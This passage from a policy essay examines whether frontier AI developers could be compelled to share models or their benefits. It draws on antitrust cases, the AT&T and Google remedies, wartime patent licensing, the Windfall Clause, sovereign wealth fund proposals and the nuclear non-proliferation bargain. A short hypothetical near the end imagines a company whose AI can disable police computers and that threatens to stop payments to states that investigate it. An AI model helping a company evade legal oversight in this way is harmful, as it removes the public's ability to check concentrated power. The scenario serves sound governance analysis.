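Bronner lost because it could sell its papers by post and in shops. The Court added that being too small to afford a delivery network did not entitle Bronner to use its rival's. Bronner would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with as large a circulation as its rival. A startup that can't afford a $1 billion training run would fail the same test, because OpenAI and Google can afford one.

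In February 2025, the Court relaxed the third condition in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app from Enel X, an Italian company, for finding and booking charging stations. The Court ruled that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as for itself. Refusing access can be an abuse if access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The dominant company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it may have to develop what the rival needs within a reasonable time, and it can charge for the work.

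A model that only its developer's staff have ever used almost certainly falls under *Bronner*, because the developer didn't build it for outsiders. A rival might argue that the real platform is the developer's hosting service, which is open to thousands of companies, and that the internal model is just a feature missing from it. That argument would be stronger after a limited release such as Project Glasswing, because outsiders would already be using the model. The rival would still have to prove that the developer is dominant. The developer could also argue that fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons is an objective justification for refusing access, even if its own platform is safe.

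Neither standard is therefore likely to apply to a model that its developer has never offered to anyone, which is the kind that matters most for exclusive control. To open such a model, a legislature would have to create a new legal duty.

### Neutrality duties for AI models

Ramzanali and Wheeler, who once chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, want AI companies to have a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies did. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Nearly all the AI startups in one well-known training programme depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also compete with their customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid these companies from cutting off a customer for competing with them, giving it slower or worse service, or using its data to copy its product.

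Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues against intervening before anyone has shown harm. He points out that digital markets often change leaders suddenly, as when the iPhone and Android phones displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. He also finds that AI developers typically have partnerships with several large technology companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to shut out competitors. In his view, these partnerships mostly let developers concentrate on research while larger companies supply money and computing power.

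Barnett mainly criticizes official suspicion of such partnerships, but his argument also applies to access duties. It is persuasive for products on public sale, since every competitor could buy a Nokia phone and see what it had to beat, but less so for an internal model, which its developer could use to extend a lead that competitors can't see. Waiting for proof of harm is also riskier if the harm is a company escaping legal control.

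Besanson and Celani propose something between these positions, which they call Neutral Inference. Their duties would apply only when three conditions hold:

- Other companies' products rely on an AI service and would find it costly to switch.
- The service's owner competes with those products.
- The owner can quietly make its service worse for them.

The claimant would not have to prove that the service is indispensable. Besanson and Celani expect harm to come from small, lasting disadvantages more than from outright refusals. They cite research suggesting that a platform may profit most by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because its customers value the variety the rivals provide.

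The proposal would give the owner three duties. The owner would have to provide equal service quality, which the proposed audit would check. It would also have to keep records of how its AI chooses among outside tools. The records would show, for example, if an AI assistant asked to book a hotel always picked a site that pays its developer. Finally, the owner would have to offer similar customers similar terms, with a fast procedure for disputes. Penalties would depend on the owner's income from the service.

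These proposals protect companies that build products on AI models, so they cover only part of the internal-public gap. Either proposal could forbid Anthropic from running its own coding tool on a better model than it sold to competing tools. But neither would apply if Anthropic used the better model only to help its researchers design the next one, because it would not be treating any customer worse than its own products.

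Neither proposal is law. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, to generative AI services.

### The AT&T decree of 1956

Compulsory licensing has a longer record, and economists have measured its effects. In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and Bell refused to license its patents to competitors. A 1956 settlement left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

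The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, according to *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Most came from Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor. Because Bell Labs had worked on military projects and basic science, 58% of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners, which the decree did not affect. In the earlier version, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 citations in total. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds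 of the increase.

Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the government had been trying to open. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could now legally make Bell's equipment but had almost nobody to sell it to.

This evidence supports sharing AI capabilities more as a way to help other industries than as a way to end a monopoly. A drug company with access to a developer's best model might resemble the early chip makers that used Bell's inventions. A new AI developer would be in a worse position, because it would also need chips and customers, and the leading companies have most of both. Even the benefit to other industries might be smaller for AI, because the 1956 decree kept Bell out of the markets where its patents did the most good, whereas an AI developer under a sharing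 order could use the same model to compete with the drug company.

### German patents after the First World War

The United States confiscated German-owned patents under a wartime law and licensed them to American firms from 1919. German companies had dominated synthetic chemistry. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 727 licensed chemical patents to see whether American inventors became more productive in the fields those patents covered.

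They divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent, and compared how patenting by Americans changed in the licensed fields and in the rest. After licensing, Americans obtained about 0.15 more patents a year per licensed field than in other fields, against an average of 0.62. Their estimates put the increase at about 20–25%. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such increase, which suggests that worldwide interest in those fields does not fully explain the American one.

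The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. A patent is supposed to explain an invention, but the German company BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent, and failed.

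Unlike the Bell decree, this programme helped firms in the patent owners' own industry. But the war had temporarily removed German competition, and tariffs later protected American chemical firms. A company that receives a rival's AI model would have no such protection and might not have nine years.

### The Google search order

The closest modern order is in the US government's case against Google, and it already includes AI companies. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The contracts covered half of all US searches and kept competitors from getting the user data they needed to improve.

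His final judgment followed in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) and other accounts describe four things that Google must provide:

| What Google must provide | How often or how long | What it gives a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Data from its search index, such as lists of web pages and their spam scores | Once | A head start on building an index |
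| User data, such as searches, clicks and time spent on a page | A limited number of times | Material for improving its results |
| Search results | Five years | Good answers while it builds its own search engine |
| Text advertisements | Five years | Income while it grows |

In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches, and the limit falls after that. The limit is meant to make rivals build their own search engines. Google can charge for the data and the services, and it doesn't have to share data that is largely the product of its own engineering.

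Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use these rights. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that such a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security, and have a plan to compete in search or search advertising. AI companies that meet these conditions are eligible because chatbots increasingly answer questions people used to type into search engines. The judge named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their status.

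Every recipient must qualify again each year. The government had called this red tape and proposed auditing companies that aroused suspicion instead. The judge replied that an audit would probably come after the damage was done. Google must also disguise user data before releasing it, for example by adding random errors or making details less precise, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling*.

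A committee of technical experts advises on who qualifies, and applicants describe their business plans to it. Google wanted its outside lawyers to see those plans automatically, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) allowed access only when Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to judge an application. Any AI mandate would also have to deal with rivals' access to applicants' plans, and an AI company applying to use a rival's best research model would have to reveal even more sensitive ones.

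*Trinko* didn't prevent any of this, because the judge was ordering a remedy for Google's illegal contracts. He still quoted its warning that a court should not impose a "duty to deal that it cannot explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". An AI developer that got ahead through good research has committed no such violation. If a developer had instead illegally blocked competitors, perhaps through exclusive contracts for chips, a court could consider access to its model as part of the remedy.

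Such a court would be more likely to order hosted access than a transfer of model weights. In 2004, the court now hearing Google's appeal upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information that other companies' software needed to work with Windows. In the same judgment, it upheld a lower court's refusal to make Microsoft give away its web browser's source code. The Justice Department defends the Google order partly by contrasting it with that source-code proposal, which would have given rivals a permanent free licence. Ordering a developer to hand over its model weights would be closer to the rejected proposal.

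In December 2026 Google's appeal is still undecided. Google filed its notice of appeal in January and is asking the court to overturn the entire ruling against it, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google also argues that the judge should have estimated how much better rivals would have done without the illegal contracts. The government replies that the law doesn't require this, and it has filed its own appeal to stop Google from paying companies such as Apple for default placement. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

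### Published patents and secret weights

A patent's owner has already described the invention in public, so a compulsory licence mainly removes a legal ban on using it. Model weights are secret, so an order to share them would give the recipient something it could not otherwise have. The order would also work much faster than the German patents did, because a company with enough chips could run a copied model the same day, while American chemists spent years learning what BASF had left out of its patents.

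That speed makes mistakes harder to correct. An appeals court could overturn an order to share weights, but it couldn't get the weights back. A judge would therefore have a strong reason to suspend such an order until all appeals had ended.

Dangerous capabilities also make it harder to choose the recipients. Bell's patents were open to any applicant, and a careless licensee mostly endangered its own customers, whereas a careless company with an unfiltered hacking model could endanger hospitals in other countries. The Google order's security tests are a better starting point than the older licences, but renewing a recipient's status once a year would be far too slow for a model that criminals could misuse within hours.

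### Years for a judgment, months for a model

Legal action has usually taken longer than a frontier model stays ahead.

| Case | Start | Access for others |
|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents | Wartime law of 1917 | Licences from 1919, with the full effect eight or nine years later |
| AT&T decree | Lawsuit in 1949 | Free licences in 1956 |
| Google search | Lawsuit in October 2020 | Data-sharing still months away in May 2026 |

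In May 2026, Judge Mehta refused to suspend the sharing requirements during Google's appeal because any harm from them was not yet imminent, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported. The parties are still arguing over details, and Google has told the court that the government's proposed measures go beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

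The Google search lawsuit took a little over five years to reach a final judgment. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best AI model would improve by about 72 points in that time. AI chatbots played little part in the case when the trial on Google's liability began in 2023, but they were central to the 2025 hearing on remedies.

A patent licence can last for the rest of the patent's life, and the invention may stay useful throughout. An order to share one named AI model, however, would be nearly useless by the time it took effect. A useful order would have to cover whichever model was the developer's best at the time, including models not yet built. A court would then be supervising the company's research indefinitely, the kind of duty the US Supreme Court warned against in *Trinko*. A regulator with its own technical staff and the power to issue temporary orders would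 be better suited to the job.

### Compensation

A developer forced to share could demand payment from the government. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto, which had given pesticide data to a federal agency, could seek compensation for data submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow wider use.

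A sharing law that applied only to future models would therefore be legally safer than one that opened existing ones. But Monsanto accepted the new rules in return for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff isn't asking for permission to sell anything, so it could argue that it made no such bargain.

The compensation could be large. If publishing its weights cost Anthropic a tenth of a year's revenue, at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, it would lose about $4.6 billion. Providing hosted access at a fair price would cost it much less, so there would be less to compensate. The pesticide law offers a way to set the price. Under that law, later applicants can rely on an earlier company's data if they pay for it, and an arbitrator decides the amount if the companies can't agree.

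### Whether developers would still invest

Companies often warn that compulsory licences discourage research. When Brazil issued one for Merck's HIV drug in 2007, Merck called the decision an expropriation that would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about AI, expecting developers to invest less if they can't earn high profits for a few months.

Economists tested this by also studying the German inventors who lost control of their patents. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* summarises research by Baten, Bianchi and Moser on nearly 80,000 German chemical patents. After 1918, German inventors' patenting rose by 28% in fields where American firms had licensed German patents, compared with other chemical fields. Some of the extra patents were probably strategic and of low value, but high-quality patents still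 rose by 17%. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition, so the owners may have worked harder because they had new rivals.

This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question for AI. The confiscation was a single wartime event in one foreign market, and German companies could expect to keep the profits from later inventions elsewhere. Under a permanent mandate, a developer would know before starting each training run that it would have to share the result. The Bell decree is limited in a similar way, since its free licences covered patents that Bell already had.

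Exclusive control can also reduce investment by everyone else. In the Google case, the judge found that venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone" and that Google's payments, $20 billion in 2022 alone, discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. A sharing mandate might therefore cause the leader to invest less and its competitors to invest more.

How much the leader's incentive falls depends on when sharing begins and what rivals pay. Suppose a model costs I to develop and succeeds with probability q. It then stays ahead for T months. The developer earns m a month while it has sole use, and f a month, including rivals' fees, once it has to share after s months. It expects to recover its costs if:

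q × [m × s + f × (T − s)] ≥ I

A hypothetical model costs $1 billion and has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns $500 million a month for the four months it stays ahead and exclusive. Without sharing, the developer expects to earn $1.6 billion.

| When sharing begins | Monthly earnings the developer then needs to recover its costs |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $312.5 million |
| After two months | $125 million |
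| After two and a half months | Nothing |

A short delay therefore protects investment about as well as a high fee, without the risk that rivals will find it cheaper to build their own model than to pay for access. However, the calculation includes only sales. If the model's main value is in speeding up the developer's own research, two months of sole use might be worth far more than $1 billion, and the mandate is supposed to limit that head start.

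## Sharing the benefits of AI instead of its capabilities

A government could let a developer keep its lead and take a share of the money it earns. That would avoid a dispute over trade secrets, and paying people a dividend doesn't help them write attack code. This is one form of benefit sharing, which means spreading the income, services or resources that AI yields, with or without access to the strongest models.

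### Three motives and three means

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define international benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader ...". They find three motives for it. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Governments with leading AI companies also have geopolitical aims, such as winning support for their export controls.

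The report also lists three things that a company or government could share.

| What it shares | Examples | Whether this is capability sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training methods, skilled staff | Partly, since recipients can build or run their own models |
| Access to AI systems | Subsidised hosted access, lower prices in poor countries, open weights | Yes |
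| Financial proceeds | Cash payments, company shares, a global development fund | No |

Cheaper access is both benefit sharing and capability sharing. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average person's yearly income in a low-income country. Cutting that price would help people there and add little danger, because anyone with a credit card could already use the model. Helping people conflicts with limiting danger only for models that a developer is afraid to sell. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing such models with the most sensitive abilities removed, but they expect this to be difficult and perhaps not very useful.

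Money is more flexible than access or chips. A country with an unreliable electricity supply can spend it on power lines first. The country could also buy chips for a weapons programme, so giving money doesn't rule out proliferation, though it provides much less direct help than giving a copy of a model.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known plan for sharing money, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise, before they are rich, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The amount depends on how a company's profit compares with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

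| Part of the year's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the report's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

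Today's companies would owe nothing or very little. With gross world product at roughly $120 trillion, a company would start paying once its yearly profit reached $120 billion. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Even a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion.

Higher rates would raise more money, but profit would still be a poor guide to exclusive control. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff earns nothing from selling it. If it also spends all its income on chips, it may report no profit while it extends its lead over competitors.

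Companies might sign because an unlikely, distant payment is cheap to promise. In an earlier, shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed that a company had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion. Discounted at 10% a year, its promise would cost about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 30%, it would cost $19.5 billion. The 2020 report therefore warned that time to get companies to sign was running out. Companies now have a much better idea of what they would be giving up.

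OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may be worth more than the profits above the cap would have been, but the public had no vote on the exchange.

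### Public funds and taxes on AI income

Recent proposals rely more on governments. OpenAI published policy ideas on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). They include a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen. DevStyler reports that they also include higher taxes on capital, levies on sustained AI profits and possible taxes on automation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

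In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a plan for OpenAI to donate shares, while Anthropic was "sitting it out". The following month, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reported talks about the size of the gift. The Fulcrum estimates the total would be around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta each gave 5% as well.

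Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take ten times that share, through a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His office expects a 5% annual dividend from the $7 trillion fund to pay every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The same 5% on an $800 billion fund would pay each person about $118.

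| Proposal | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the largest AI companies' stock, with votes | Bernie Sanders | Bill introduced on June 18, 2026 |
| 5% of each company's stock, as a gift | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Reported talks in July 2026 |
| Taxes on capital, AI profits and automation | OpenAI | Ideas for discussion |
| A British National AI Dividend Fund | Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament | Proposed in August 2026 |
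| A Windfall Trust in which everyone on earth would hold a share | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Research on its design |

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) wants his fund to help pay for data centres as well as share the wealth from them. The Future of Life Institute imagines the Windfall Trust getting its first capital from a small share of AI's profits.

About seven in ten Americans supported a 50% transfer to public ownership in a June survey, according to Fortune. But the $1,000 payment would be hard to deliver. A fund with half the shares gets half the dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but it would then lose votes. Cameron (2026) also objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very unlike the industries behind most sovereign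 wealth funds. An AI startup can move to another country, unlike Norway's oil.

### The nuclear bargain

Civilian nuclear power is the closest precedent for sharing a dangerous technology's benefits while restricting its dangerous uses. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned the offer into a bargain in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return, members with the technology promised to help others use it peacefully, and all members promised to pursue disarmament.

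Some of the help arrived. About 30 countries run nuclear power plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. But the plants were mostly commercial sales, and the agency's main aid fund was only about €90 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries it supported.

One article of the treaty was similar to hosted access. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and the article promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price that excluded research costs. The nuclear powers would keep control of the devices. No country ever used the arrangement, because the explosions proved impractical and spread radioactive fallout.

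Nuclear weapons spread too, though less than many people had feared. Four countries besides the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers now have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty.

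Recipients had little power to enforce the promises made to them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to disarm. The United States and five others did not accept the court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken an obligation. The United States also agreed in 1963 to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but stopped after a 1978 American law tightened export rules. France then took over the supply, which protected India more than the agreement did.

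In one respect, AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept safeguards.

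Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. Ordinary power-station fuel needs much more enrichment before it can make a bomb, whereas a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. A thief can also copy model weights and leave the original in place. Hosted access keeps the weights with the developer, but a country that relies on it loses the model as soon as access is cut off, whereas a country with a year's uranium in storage can keep generating power after its supplier stops deliveries.

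### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

The case for sharing benefits instead of capabilities, and the main objection to it, come down to five claims:

1. Most people want what AI produces, such as income and medicine, more than they want to run a frontier model.
2. A company or government can provide these things without spreading dangerous capabilities.
3. Benefit sharing can therefore give people much of what they want with less proliferation.
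4. A promise to share lasts only while the giver wants to keep it or somebody can enforce it.
5. A developer with exclusive control may be too powerful for anyone to enforce a promise against it.

The first three claims are broadly right. A patient can benefit from a drug that AI helped discover without having access to the model. A believable promise of money might also reduce the pressure on developers to race. In the earlier game where a tool costs 4 to develop and is worth 3, both developers invest because a sole user takes 5 from its rival. If a sole user had to pay its rival more than 4 in compensation, neither would invest. Dennis and colleagues similarly expect countries to have less reason to race if they trust the winner to share. But a rival that doubts it will be paid will still invest.

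To test the last two claims, suppose a company automates most work and pays every American $20,000 a year. The company can afford the annual cost of $6.8 trillion, and nobody has a legal right to the money. Poverty almost disappears. Then a newspaper reports that the chief executive has been reading judges' private messages, and the company announces that it will stop paying residents of any state that investigates.

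The threat probably fails if the company still depends on other people, because a government can freeze its accounts, arrest the executive or cut the power to its data centres, and employees can refuse to help. It may work if the company's AI can disable the police's computers and do the employees' jobs. Many recipients will have given up their jobs and savings by then, so stopping the payments could leave them worse off than if they had never been paid. Doubling the payment to $40,000 would give them more to lose.

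The payments give the company power even if it never makes a threat. The newspaper's owner, who also lives on the payments, might decide not to print the story. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination and argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master can change his mind.

### Shares, courts, savings and chips

Voting shares would give the public some control over AI companies as well as income. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said public representatives could tell the owners, "sorry, you can't do that." Public directors could also learn about an unreleased model by asking to see company records. But their votes count only while courts can make the company comply with those votes.

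The public's representatives could also abuse their position. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the commissioners would have sweeping influence over both AI and the wider economy. The president would choose them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. That is better than letting the president choose alone, but a president who won over four commissioners would gain great power over every large AI company.

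Shares without votes could weaken the existing checks. If a capability-sharing law cut the value of an $800 billion fund by 10%, the government would lose $80 billion, so it would have a reason to protect the companies' lead. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports similar worries about conflicts of interest in the government's existing holdings. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that AI companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation.

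A binding contract is stronger than a voluntary payment, and O'Keefe and colleagues close several loopholes. Their clause would count subsidiaries' profits, and a company that sold its best AI would owe a share of the price. Some breaches would still be hard to prove. In a forum discussion, Greenman accepts that courts can deal with a company that earns a windfall and doesn't pay, but he asks what would happen if a company sold a business unit earlier, when a few insiders think the unit has a 30% chance of producing the windfall and most people don't. If the buyer were a friendly firm that hadn't signed, and the unit sold cheaply, a judge might see nothing wrong with the price. O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that the clause probably can't by itself stop a company that deliberately ignores its obligations.

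Paying in advance avoids this problem, because a company can't stop a payment it has already made. But at a 5% return, paying every American $20,000 a year would take a fund of $136 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A fund that could exist before the windfall would pay far less. Its investments would also involve a tradeoff. AI shares would gain most if AI took over the economy, but their dividends would depend on the developers. Land and shares in other companies would depend less on the developers but might not keep up.

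Sharing benefits in the form of computing power gives recipients some power of their own if the chips are on their territory and they have a good model to run. It also brings back the risk of misuse. Dennis and colleagues discuss monitoring how recipients use shared chips, but point out that such monitoring could undermine the independence the chips were meant to provide.

### Welfare, fairness and checks on power

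Sharing AI's benefits improves welfare more than sharing its capabilities does. Cash, cheap medicine and ordinary public models can reach people who would have no use for an unreleased model, and a government can start taxing AI profits without first deciding who can safely be trusted with a model that can hack.

Sharing AI's benefits serves fairness only to the extent that the money is shared worldwide. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing profits would compensate people for the centuries of human work behind AI's training data, and most of those people were not American. Dividing Sanders's $350 billion among everyone on earth would give each person about $43 a year, or nearly 4% of average income in a country at the top of the low-income range. Governments have a poor record of giving money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of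 giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A Windfall Clause could send money abroad without a parliamentary vote, but no major developer has signed one.

Benefit sharing alone can do little to check power. A secure income helps people strike, sue or publish, but only if the developer they oppose can't cut off that income. Public funds could also pay for oversight. One percent of $350 billion would give each of 87 legislative offices $40 million a year to spend on AI, but without a sharing mandate, developers would still decide which models those offices could use.
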